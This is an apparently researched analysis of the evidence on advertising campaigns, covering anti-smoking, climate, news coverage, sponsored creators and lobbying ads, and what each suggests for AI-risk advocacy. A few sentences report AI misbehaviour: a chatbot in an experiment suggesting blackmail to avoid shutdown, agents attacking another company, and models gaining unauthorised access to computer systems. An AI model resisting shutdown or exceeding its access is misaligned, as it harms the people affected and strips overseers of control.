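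This is the only randomised test of Truth's television ads described here, and it found no effect. But it was a poor test, because only two communities got the extra ads and most teenagers elsewhere had apparently heard of the campaign anyway. Davis and colleagues resorted to comparing teenagers who remembered the ads with those who did not, which is a much weaker method. Fewer than half of the original 34,740 pupils completed all three surveys.

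### Florida after the ads stopped

Florida cut the programme's budget from $78 million to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and finally to $1 million in 2003. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media Campaign* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) compared telephone surveys of about 1,800 young people taken during the campaign with two taken after it. The table shows the change in the share who smoked, as a percentage of the share at the start of each period.

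| Period | All aged 12 to 17 | 15 and under | 16 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the ads, 1998 to 2001 | −31.3% | −18.6% | −34.9% |
| After the ads, 2001 to 2004 | −14.6% | Slight rise, could be chance | −26.1% |
| After the ads, 2004 to 2006 | +6.8%, could be chance | +11.9%, could be chance | +21.2% |

The fall in teenage smoking during the campaign was probably not just a national trend. Niederdeppe, Farrelly and Haviland (2004), in *Confirming 'truth'*, found that Florida's teenagers smoked about as much as teenagers elsewhere before Truth and substantially less by 2001–2002.

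The 21.2% rise in smoking among those aged 16 and over is thin evidence that smoking returns when the ads stop, though people often cite it as proof. Dietz and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the direction they predicted, and the result only just reached significance. Under the more usual two-tailed test, chance would produce a change that large about one time in nine. They also had no comparison state, so something other than the missing ads could have caused the rise. Even after the rise, the share of older teenagers who smoked was about 42% lower than in 1998.

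More surprisingly, smoking kept falling between 2001 and 2004 without the campaign, whereas the effect of political ads on television mostly fades within a week or two. In 2004, 64% of the young people surveyed could still identify the campaign. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the ads' effect on children who saw them at 12 or 13 lasted into their later teens, and that smoking rose only once teenagers who had barely seen the campaign replaced them.

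Colston, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no lasting effect nationally. They used survey data from 2000 to 2017 to follow pupils from their last year of school until they were 19 or 20. Those who lived where Truth and state campaigns had advertised more in the year before the first survey were no less likely to start smoking, or to start smoking daily.

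This is weak evidence against a long-lasting effect. The main analysis included only people who had reached 18 without smoking, so it left out the teenagers Truth was most concerned about. About 4.5% of its 7,502 participants, roughly 340 people, started smoking. They were spread over four levels of exposure, so the study could easily have missed a 20% reduction in risk. Colston and colleagues add that television ratings don't measure what young people see online. They think the ads probably had a short-term effect that did not last.

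### A later test, The Real Cost

In February 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) launched The Real Cost, a national campaign for 12- to 17-year-olds with the slogan "Every cigarette costs you something". Its early ads focused on damage to looks, loss of control through addiction, and toxic chemicals. Unlike Truth, it did not make the tobacco companies its main target.

Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young people who had never smoked. At each survey, they played the ads and asked participants how often they had seen them. Frequent viewers had 30% lower odds of starting to smoke than those who had rarely or never seen the ads (confidence interval 9% to 45%). Applied to the whole country, that is about 350,000 fewer young people starting to smoke by March 2016.

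Like the survey by Davis and colleagues, this study is weakened by its reliance on memory, because cautious teenagers might both remember anti-smoking ads and avoid cigarettes. But such teenagers would presumably also avoid marijuana, and the researchers found no link between seeing the ads and starting to use marijuana. A later analysis of the same young people used the amount of advertising in each media market instead of memory, and it also found less smoking where there were more ads.

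### What a campaign about AI could copy

Truth was based on the theory that people respond when they learn that a company has deceived them. It used the tobacco industry's own statements, much as MIRI's "Do not accept" quotes AI companies' staff and lists promises the companies have broken. The Real Cost suggests that a campaign can work without a company as its opponent, so a safety group should not assume that it needs to attack "Big Tech".

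Repetition is easier to copy in principle, because it only takes money. A campaign that reaches each adult five times and then stops is very different from one that reached teenagers a hundred times over several years.

Truth also chose a narrow audience, teenagers open to smoking, and checked that its ads appealed to them. FLI showed its films to the general public in five states. Public First Action's project for conservatives is closer to Truth's approach.

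The biggest difference between Truth ads and ads about AI risk is what viewers can do in response. A teenager who believes a Truth ad can refuse a cigarette the same evening, which is the campaign's goal. A person who believes an ad about AI risk can only press a legislator to act. Most smokers also start young, so a teenager who doesn't start is likely to remain a nonsmoker without further advertising. Opinions about AI don't last in this way. The closest equivalent is a law, which stays in force after the public forgets the ad that helped pass it.

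Truth could also state the harm as a fact. By 2000 no serious scientist disputed that smoking kills, and 1,200 people a day were already dying from it. Human extinction from AI is a prediction, and experts disagree about how likely it is. Ads about a cyberattack by AI agents or a chatbot's part in a suicide are closer to "Body Bags" than ads about superintelligence are, because they can describe something that has happened.

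In three years the foundation spent about 40 times FLI's ceiling of $8 million, and the money came from a legal settlement that the tobacco companies could not back out of. AI safety groups depend on donors who can stop giving. Settlement money could still be cut, as it was in Florida, and the National Cancer Institute (2008) lists lobbying elected officials and diverting funds from campaigns among the industry's methods of weakening state programmes. By 2005 the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids was calling for Truth's funding to be restored. Truth survived, and its relaunch cost $162 million from 2014 to 2016, according to Weir, Cantrell and colleagues. AI companies, unlike cigarette makers, can also answer their critics on television.

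The AI campaign most like Truth would try to persuade teenagers not to confide in companion chatbots, or parents not to let them. It would have a personal behaviour to change, documented cases of harm, a narrow audience and a company to blame. Researchers could measure its success by how many teenagers use the chatbots. The smoking studies don't show whether parents persuaded by such a campaign would then support rules for more powerful AI systems.

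## Climate advertising and the "We" campaign

The Alliance for Climate Protection, chaired by former US vice president Al Gore, launched the "We" campaign on climate change in April 2008. Unlike Truth, the campaign set out to make the public demand a law, which makes it the closest large precedent for most AI-risk campaigns. By the end of 2010 fewer Americans believed in global warming, and the climate bill had died in the Senate. This is weak evidence that such campaigns fail, because the Alliance spent much less than it had announced and nobody knows how opinion would have changed without the ads. In 2019 a controlled test of a very different kind of climate ad found large effects on Republicans.

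### The plan

The Alliance said it would spend $300 million over three years and mobilise 10 million volunteers. According to Grist, an environmental news site, Gore thought politicians would stay timid on climate until the public demanded otherwise, and that changing laws mattered far more than changing light bulbs. The Alliance's chief executive, Cathy Zoi, set a target of getting 70% of the public to see the problem as urgent and solvable, and to make it one of their top three voting issues.

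The Alliance's research suggested that only about 18% of Americans opposed climate action on ideological grounds, so the Alliance considered everyone else reachable. Around 10% were already activists and 35% were taking small steps. Zoi described the rest as "fearful and confused".

The campaign had three parts. It opened with "Anthem", a television ad narrated by the actor William H. Macy, which compared the fight against climate change to D-Day, the civil rights movement and the moon landing. The next ads paired political opponents, such as the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and the Republican Newt Gingrich, to make the subject nonpartisan. The last part was online mobilisation, for which the Alliance set aside 20% to 25% of its money. Zoi planned to talk more about economic opportunity as the campaign went on.

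Zoi told Grist that the Alliance would first inform people and eventually push for policies, including a mandatory cap on carbon emissions. At the start, its website asked supporters to take actions such as urging lenders to consider the climate before financing coal plants, according to ClickZ's *Gore's 'We' Campaign to Pack Digital Wallop*. More than a million people had signed up by then. A Facebook cause that raised money for the Alliance and one other beneficiary had 1.8 million members, who had given $23,000 in total, or about a cent each.

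### What the Alliance spent

The best figures come from *Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011), a study of the fight over the climate bill by a communication researcher at American University. It found that the Alliance and its sister organisation spent $115 million on all their activities in 2008 and 2009, compared with the $200 million they would have spent at the publicised rate of $100 million a year. Advertising accounted for $34 million in 2009, about a third of the publicised annual amount. The study had no figures for 2010. By the end of 2009 the Alliance had signed up 2.5 million people, a quarter of its target.

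The Alliance for Climate Protection's income fell from about $88 million in 2008 to $27 million in 2009. The recession is an obvious possible explanation, though Nisbet's figures don't show why donors gave less.

The $34 million came to about 15 cents per adult nationwide, close to FLI's budget per adult in North Carolina. At the $30 CPM assumed for FLI, it would buy about 490 GRPs, or five exposures per adult in a year. In Texas, 1,000 GRPs of Governor Perry's ads in a week gained him almost five points, which soon vanished. If climate ads worked as well, 490 GRPs spread over 52 weeks would keep opinion less than a tenth of a point higher at any one time, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. When the campaign launched, the marketing professor John Murry told WARC, a marketing news service, that even $100 million a year looked small, since Coca-Cola and Pepsi each spent over $1 billion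 a year promoting soft drinks.

The announcement also helped a coal industry group, the American Coalition for Clean Coal, which pointed to Gore's presumed $100 million to raise more money from its own members. The group spent $31 million on ads in 2009, nearly as much as the Alliance did. An AI group that publicises the most it might spend, as FLI did, risks helping its opponents raise money in the same way.

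### Concern fell and the bill died

Around the time the "We" campaign launched, 68% of Americans believed in global warming, according to a Yale/GfK survey cited by ClickZ. Good Morning America's *Tailoring climate change messaging for conservatives could shift understanding of crisis* reports that only 57% thought it was happening by 2010. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, so the drop is approximate.

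The environment also became a lower priority for the public. In Pew polls that Nisbet used, 57% of Americans named it a top policy priority in 2007, the same share that named jobs. By January 2009, nine months into the campaign, 41% named the environment and 83% named jobs. Only 30% named global warming, far from Zoi's target.

The bill would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It passed the House of Representatives in June 2009 and failed in the Senate in August 2010. An unnamed Obama administration official complained that environmental groups had spent about $100 million and "weren't able to get a single Republican convert".

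Time's *Battling Over the Climate War* lists several other reasons for the failure. Unemployment was high, the White House put health care first, and the bill needed 60 votes in a Senate that gives industrial and farming states extra weight. The bill could still have failed even if a campaign had persuaded most of the public.

### Why the polls don't show what the ads did

The recession alone could account for much of the drop in concern. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen, whose work Nisbet describes, found that people in states with higher unemployment searched Google less for information about global warming and were less concerned about it. In California, a large rise in a county's unemployment rate could cut the priority people gave the environment by as much as half. Psychologists say people have a "finite pool of worry", and losing a job fills it faster than a distant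 change in the climate does.

None of this shows whether the ads worked. They saved two points if belief would otherwise have fallen to 55%, but did harm if it would have fallen only to 59%. The Alliance planned to keep polling the public, but tracking polls have no control group. Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of the "We" campaign, or even a comparison of media markets like the one for Truth.

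### How climate became a party question

A national average can also hide two groups moving in opposite directions. In 1997 the Clinton White House campaigned for an international climate treaty, and news coverage of climate change rose steeply. Nisbet recounts an analysis by Jon Krosnick and Allyson Holbrooke, who found that overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats became more concerned and strong Republicans more dismissive. The gap between the parties on whether climate change was real grew from 5 to 18 points.

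Democrats and Republicans were divided over global warming before the "We" ads started in April 2008. In 2002, 56% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans told Gallup that its effects had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans said so. The ads started too late to have caused most of the increase in this gap.

Gore was an awkward person to unite the country on climate change. Two months after the campaign began, he endorsed Barack Obama, and that August he spoke at the Democratic convention. The Alliance meant its television ads to remove partisanship from the issue, yet it also bought search ads that showed "Stand with Al Gore" to anyone who looked up his name. His favourability fell from 58% in 2007 to 44% in 2010. Nisbet blames Republicans for much of the division but thinks Gore contributed by pairing his climate message with attacks on them. The Breakthrough Institute's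 *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* makes a similar case about liberal leaders in general.

The blogger Joe Romm disagreed in Grist's *A leading expert withdraws his name from Climate Shift report* (2011). He pointed to the ad with Gingrich and Pelosi as outreach to Republicans. Gingrich and many other prominent Republicans had supported cap-and-trade before turning against it in 2009, so Romm thought something other than Gore must have changed their minds. Romm is right that the timing fits a Republican reaction to a Democratic president's bill. But Gore may still have made the earlier division worse, and the polls can't separate his influence from that of Republican leaders.

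People's dislike of a policy can also change what they say about the facts. In a 2010 paper that Nisbet cites, three polling experts argued that many Republicans who doubted human-caused warming were really expressing "antipathy toward the solution". If so, ads offering more evidence of warming would not address their objection. Rode and Ditto (2021) concluded that because recent growth in concern was largely confined to Democrats, reducing the partisan division would require efforts aimed at Republicans and others who are sceptical or unconcerned.

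### Did the climate campaigners have less money?

Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million by the conservative groups and industry associations that opposed the bill. He suggested that the effort to pass it "may have been the best-financed political cause in American history", although many environmentalists blamed the bill's failure on its opponents' spending.

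Romm attacked *Climate Shift* days before its release. He worked for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank that had campaigned for the bill. The sociologist Robert Brulle, whom Nisbet had paid to review the study, withdrew his name and returned the cheque.

Nisbet assumed that conservation groups spent 10% of their budgets on climate and energy. The researcher Thomas Webler checked this against the World Wildlife Fund's tax return and thought 10% was far too high. But the conservation category contributes only $39 million of the $394 million, so removing it would not reverse the comparison.

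A stronger objection is that tax rules let charities lobby only a little, and just 19% of the environmental money came from groups free to lobby without limit. Romm calculated in Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) that this left environmentalists roughly $75 million, against $173 million to $220 million for their opponents. Nisbet had already pointed out the restriction. The restriction matters less for advertising, because charities may still buy "general education" ads that call for a cap on emissions without backing a particular bill.

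Both sides' lobbying figures are unreliable. Nisbet measured the influence available to the bill's supporters by adding up everything that companies such as General Electric and BP spent on lobbying, including lobbying on other subjects. Romm preferred a ratio of eight to one in the opponents' favour, which compares the oil and gas industry's lobbying with that of environmental groups. That ratio has a similar flaw, since oil companies also lobbied on other subjects, and BP and Shell officially supported cap-and-trade.

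Nisbet and Romm disagree less about advertising. By Nisbet's count, the Alliance and three other environmental groups spent $47.7 million on ads in 2009, and five opponents spent $167 million, about 3.5 times as much. But $71 million of the opponents' total came from the US Chamber of Commerce, which spent much of its money fighting health care reform. Without the Chamber, the ratio is two to one. Romm put the ratio at almost five to one by adding image ads by ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron, but the figures for those ads are from 2010.

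Opponents therefore probably bought at least twice as much advertising as the environmental groups, and their ads may have offset some of the effect of the Alliance's ads. But spending alone doesn't decide these fights. Nisbet cites a study of nearly 100 policy issues in which the side with less money was no more likely to lose. In November 2010, when national belief in warming was low, Californians rejected a ballot measure that would have halted the state's climate law. The law's defenders had raised $25 million to their opponents' $10.6 million and won by 61% to 39%. California is an unusually green state, so the defenders might have won with less money.

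Mooney (2011), in *Miller-McCune on the Nisbet Climate Report*, objected less to the spending figures than to how Nisbet's study framed the debate. Max Boykoff, another reviewer, told *Time* that he disagreed with parts of the study but that it "raised some useful questions".

### Conservatives talking to conservatives

Eleven years after "Anthem", Matthew Goldberg and three colleagues tested climate ads in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They randomly assigned zip codes within the districts to get the ads or to serve as a control group. The ads ran on Facebook, YouTube and other websites from 19 July to 20 August 2019, and people in the advertising group saw an average of about seven. *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021) reports the results, and The Journalist's Resource describes the study in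 detail.

The videos came from a campaign called New Climate Voices. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, a former Republican congressman, the Republican president of a centrist think tank, and Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical Christian and climate scientist. The general talked about rising seas threatening military bases. The researchers wanted speakers conservatives would recognise as people like themselves.

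They surveyed 1,600 people before the ads and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them in zip codes that had received the videos. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement in the second survey.

| Statement | Republicans, no ads | Republicans, ads | Democrats, no ads | Democrats, ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
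| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | Not reported | Not reported |

The increases of seven to 16 points among Republicans are several times what political ads usually achieve. *How Trusted Messengers in Digital Ads Can Overcome Climate Change Skepticism* (Etter-Krause, 2021) also reports an 11-point rise in how important Republicans thought the issue was and a 13-point rise in worry. These two figures come from a company that ran the advertising and sells such campaigns.

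The experiment is too small for its exact numbers to be reliable. Only 540 people in the second survey were Republicans, or about 270 in each group if they split evenly. In a simple comparison, the margin of error on a difference between groups of that size is about eight points, so the seven-point rise in belief that warming is real could be due to chance. The ten- and 16-point rises are harder to attribute to chance. But the true margins are wider, because people in the same zip code tend to resemble each other. And since different people answered the two surveys, the researchers could not adjust for each person's earlier opinion.

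The researchers measured opinion only once after the ads, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The experiment also doesn't show how the ads would do in heavily Republican districts.

In a newer field experiment, *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants read a script about climate change to people on their doorsteps. The study does not fill these gaps because it reached only 158 people and did not test ads.

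### What was different in 2019

The New Climate Voices ads had an easier task than the "We" campaign because they asked viewers to accept some facts, not to support a cap on emissions that might have raised energy prices. If dislike of a policy makes people deny the problem, leaving the policy out removes one reason to resist the message. But constituents who accept that the planet is warming and still oppose the bill give a senator little political protection for voting for it. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged that changing basic beliefs does not always change what policies people support.

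The choice of audience also helped. The Alliance addressed almost everyone outside the ideologically opposed 18%. New Climate Voices used voter records and statistical models to find moderate sceptics, whom The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change* describes as conservatives who were neither alarmed nor dismissive. The targeted viewers saw about seven ads in a month, more than the Alliance's budget would have bought for the average adult in all of 2009.

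The speakers probably mattered too, but the experiment can't show how much. Every video featured a conservative, a military figure or a religious figure, and no group saw the same facts presented by a liberal politician. The large effect could have come from the facts, the targeting or the repetition. An AI group planning to hire a retired general could test the general's effect by showing half its audience the general and the other half an unknown narrator reading the same script.

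AI is less divided by party than climate is, but Democrats and Republicans already differ on it. The 16-point gap between the parties on extinction risk from AI is close to climate's 18-point gap after the White House's 1997 campaign, though the polls asked very different questions. An AI group should report its results by party. An ad that gained five points among Democrats and lost five among Republicans would look harmless on average, but it would make a bill it supported harder to pass in a legislature that Republicans control.

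## News coverage and sponsored creators compared with bought ads

In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. FLI's full $8 million, spent nationally at the $30 CPM assumed earlier, would have bought about one impression per adult, while people who follow a news story probably see it many times. News coverage can therefore reach far more people than AI-risk groups can afford to reach with ads, but the groups have little control over its content.

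An advertiser chooses the words, audience and date of an ad, while in earned media a journalist or editor makes those choices and usually adds the other side. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the safety groups' case at length but also told readers, as the groups' own ads would not, that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

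News outlets don't charge for coverage, but somebody has to brief reporters, write studies or organise protests. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, lists briefing journalists and creators among its main activities on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. A group can do this work for months and get no coverage.

### An experiment with 48 news outlets

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) provides the most direct evidence on the effects of news coverage. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed to publish articles on the same subject, within a broad policy area such as jobs, climate or immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar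 news, then randomly chose one for the articles and used the other as the control. They compared weeks rather than people because a news story can reach anyone in the country, so no group is certain to be unexposed.

They ran 35 of these trials between October 2014 and March 2016, each adding about three articles to the news. On the first day, the number of Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect was gone by the sixth day. Over the whole week there were 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of a normal day's volume. Measured against the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%.

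The articles also drew in new people, with about 3,300 more authors than usual on the first day. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, as did men and women.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 points towards the view in the articles, but people who already held that view may have been more likely to speak up. King and colleagues acknowledge this and did not survey readers. Twitter users are also a poor sample of voters.

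The numbers are hard to apply to AI in 2026. None of the 11 policy areas was AI, and the method tended to select quiet weeks. Three more articles about AI might go unnoticed in a week when a company has just disclosed an attack by its own agents. A large outlet could have a much bigger effect. King and colleagues observed that discussion of water quality rose by more than 300% on the day of a *New York Times* story about fracking, though they did not randomise that story.

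Getting people to speak up can be useful even if nobody changes their mind, since most people already favour AI regulation.

### Do people believe news more than ads?

Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, compared news with sponsored content on the same website. They invited visitors to Focus Online, a large German news site, to browse what looked like its normal home page. In the first experiment, 3,251 readers saw either a true item about a 4.9% fall in recorded crime over a year or a false one about a 24% rise. The item was presented to some readers as news and to others as sponsored content from TruthExpress.de, an outlet the researchers had made up.

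When the item appeared as news, 68.5% of readers who saw the true version then said crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false version, a gap of 33.3 points. When it appeared as sponsored content, the gap was 23.7 points, about 70% as large. Both gaps compare a true story with a false one, so the effect of a true story compared with no story would presumably be smaller.

Neither the journalism nor the paid content changed how safe people felt walking alone after dark, or whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap had similar results. An AI-risk group could conclude that people learn a fact nearly as well from paid content as from journalism, and that neither does much to increase support for a law.

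The second conclusion is less certain. Readers saw only a few sentences, which gave a statistic without arguing for anything. The newspaper opinion articles that Coppock and colleagues tested argued for policies and changed readers' views of them for at least a month. But they had almost no effect on readers' views of other issues, so an article about chatbots and children would probably do little to increase support for a ban on superintelligence.

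A source's reputation seems to matter less than one might expect. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, researchers invented a news outlet and made some readers trust it more than others did. They found some evidence that the extra trust made its opinion articles more persuasive on partisan topics, but it made no such difference on a less politicised one. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* found that unfamiliar outlets influenced people about as much as established ones when people read them, but that people avoided them.

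### Paying for someone else's audience

The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and the first months of 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's popular science channel, drew 1.8 million.

View counts like these don't measure persuasion. ControlAI also does not seem to have published what it paid, so outsiders can't work out the cost per view or per minute watched.

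A sponsored creator falls between an ad and a news story. The group pays and has some influence over the subject, while the creator supplies the audience and keeps some control of the content. The creator may not agree with the sponsor. Green, for example, said he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts might make viewers trust the episode more or make them dismiss the danger. A survey experiment could test this by showing the same episode with and without his opinion.

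Some funders support creators without paying for a particular video. FLI has paid for 30 projects through a media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it, or $1.2 million over a year, which equals its advertising budget for North Carolina. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, required about a dozen creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One of them, Janet Oganah, posts about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70% women and includes many people in the African diaspora. She said her audience might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community.

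Creators depend on attention, which can make their messages more alarming. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. A group that sponsors creators has to decide how alarming a message it can defend if a journalist checks the source.

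### Disclosure and the charge of covert promotion

Super PACs that support the AI industry accuse the "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, whose early investors included major donors to AI safety. David Sacks goes further, using the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to suggest that donors manufactured the public's fear. Sponsored videos make this charge more plausible, because viewers may mistake a paid video for a creator's independent opinion.

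Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, defended the sponsorships by citing a "massive awareness gap" and saying that much of the public now gets its information from creators. Green said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his channel, some with critics of AI companies' hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, though he thought many were at risk of being "too cozy" with them. These replies are about motives and don't settle whether viewers could tell who had paid.

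American disclosure rules don't fit these videos well. The Federal Trade Commission expects creators to disclose payment when they recommend a product, but a video about human extinction usually doesn't sell anything. Creators can at least label a sponsored episode, but a fellowship is harder to disclose because it pays for weeks of posts, none of which is obviously an ad.

The German experiment suggests that the groups would lose little by disclosing their payments. Focus Online's layout marks sponsored content clearly, and readers still learned from it. Hiding a payment is riskier, because a news story that exposes it could destroy the trust the group was paying for. The industry side runs the same risk when it pays influencers to warn about China.

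### Anthropic's "hard questions" ad

A bought ad can also become a news story. In *Inviting hard questions* (9 July 2026), Anthropic asked the public to send in their hardest questions about AI and promised to report publicly on what it was doing about them and where it might fall short. A 90-second film, "There's Hope in Hard Questions", ran extensively during the football World Cup, according to *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) by STALKR, which helped find the film's images.

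The film opens with a burning house. A voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd, with software scanning every face. Another asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones, as Landymore described it. The film later becomes more hopeful in tone. It does not appear to call for any law.

Many viewers disliked the ad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he "thought this was satire" and had checked whether the account's name was a misspelling of Claude's. Others wrote that the ad looked like a trailer for a dystopian film. In NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026), several marketing professionals said viewers would remember the apocalyptic images rather than the call for accountability. Some people defended the ad as honest, or as a sensible way for a company to earn trust.

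The coverage repeated the question about the brakes to people who had never seen the film, but it also changed the message. Anthropic's announcement listed worries about jobs, creative work, human agency and misuse, and did not mention extinction. Landymore's headline said the ad implied AI could kill everyone. A group like MIRI might have welcomed that headline, but much of the coverage was about whether Anthropic was sincere, which gave readers a reason to dismiss the warning as marketing.

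No public survey seems to have measured how the ad or the coverage changed people's views of AI risk. Anthropic's earlier Super Bowl ads, which promised that Claude would stay free of advertising, show why the amount of coverage is a poor substitute for such a survey. An analyst at the ad measurement company iSpot, quoted in Adpulp's *AI Permeates the Adver Bowl*, said the ads stirred up controversy online but did not test well with general audiences. EMARKETER reported that visits to Claude's site still rose by 6.5% afterwards. An ad that confuses people can sell a product by making its name familiar, but a warning about AI works only if people understand it.

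### How far did the news of 2026 move concern?

Anthropic's film soon competed with much larger stories. In the month it aired, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, three weeks after inviting the public to ask whether AI could be trusted, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity, and AI companies called for a slowdown.

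Public opinion seems to have moved less than the headlines suggest. Reuters/Ipsos has asked the same question since March, and in September 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share so far, but only three points above August. With 1,277 people in the September poll and a similar number in August, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the increase could be due to chance.

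Comparing different polls is worse, because the share of people who take a side can differ. About half of the people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll picked a side. Counting everyone, the negative share rose 18 points in a month, from 39% to the 57% who called AI bad for society. But among those who took a side in September, 78% were negative, so by that comparison opinion of AI improved.

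Other polls found widespread unease but don't show when it began. In mid-September, most people wanted AI development slowed and very few wanted it stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A better measure may come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey in which about 1,300 adults answered core questions about AI in February and March, and a similar number answered the same questions in June and July. A third round with the same wording would show how much opinion has changed since then.

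### Separating an ad from the news

With this much news, polls taken before and after a campaign in the summer or autumn of 2026 would be a poor measure of the ads' effect. Random assignment solves that problem, but it cannot show whether an ad would work equally well in a month with different news.

News coverage of the ad causes a different problem because it also reaches the control group. Suppose an ad raises concern by two points among the tenth of the country it reaches, and coverage of the ad raises concern by one point everywhere. The national average rises by 1.2 points, but an experiment would measure only the two-point difference between the groups, which accounts for just 0.2 points of that rise. If the coverage were mocking and lowered concern by one point everywhere, the average would fall by 0.8 points, and the experiment would still show a two-point gain.

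King and colleagues' method could measure the combined effect of ads and any coverage they attract. A group could prepare a burst of ads, pick two similar weeks, and flip a coin to decide which week the ads run. It would need to poll every week and repeat the experiment many times, which would be slow. King and colleagues needed 70 weeks of observations even though they were measuring Twitter posts, which they could count almost completely. Opinion polls are noisier, the effect of one week's ads might carry over into the next, and a single large AI incident can obscure the ads' effect for several weeks.

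## Advertising aimed at legislators and other elites

An ad can affect a law without changing many voters' minds if legislators, their staff or reporters see it and act on it. The best-known example is the "Harry and Louise" campaign against President Clinton's health plan in 1993 and 1994. A later study of much more expensive health-care ads found almost no effect on how members of Congress voted. AI groups have aimed ads at a summit in England, a governor in California and lawmakers in Washington, but there is no good evidence that any of these ads changed a decision.

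### What a legislator can learn from an ad

A legislator can infer from an ad that someone was willing to pay for it, even if no voters watch it. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that a group would spend heavily against her at the next election. Suppose also that 80% of such groups would buy a million-dollar ad campaign, but only 10% of other groups would, because most of them can't afford one. If the group buys the campaign, she should raise her estimate to about 67% (0.16 divided by 0.24). A press release would leave it at 20%, because any group can send one.

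An ad aimed at a senator shows her what voters may hear about her if she votes against the group's position. A senator who already agrees with the group gets some political cover, because someone else has made the argument in public and may defend her for acting on it. If reporters write about the ad, it also reaches people the group didn't pay to reach.

The threat still depends partly on voters, because a senator whose own polls show that nobody at home cares about the issue can ignore the threat. Ben Goddard, who created Harry and Louise, believed a campaign has to convince legislators that the wrong vote could hurt them politically, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Health Care Flashback*. For some campaigns, his firm bought no airtime outside the Washington area.

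The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that during the 108th Congress (2003–2004), advertisers spent more than $400 million on issue ads aimed mainly at members of Congress and other federal policymakers. A columnist in The Hill thought a lot of this money was wasted, because nearly 70% of the advertisers ran five or fewer ads. Five ads are far too few to change national opinion, but they may be enough for a group that only needs to reach the members of one committee.

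### Harry and Louise

In September 1993 the Health Insurance Association of America, an insurers' trade group, began running ads about Harry and Louise, a fictional middle-class couple who wanted health reform but worried about President Clinton's plan. In one ad, Louise complained that the plan would force people to buy insurance through government alliances. The campaign ran on and off for a year and cost $14 million to $20 million. In September 1994 the Senate's Democratic leader declared health legislation dead for that session, and several analysts blamed the ads.

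The insurers seem to have chosen where to advertise with elites in mind. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the ads ran heavily on CNN and Headline News. The insurers also bought time on local stations in Los Angeles, New York and Washington, which the newspaper called "the classic markets for reaching opinion leaders," and they planned to run a later ad in ten more cities that were home to key members of Congress.

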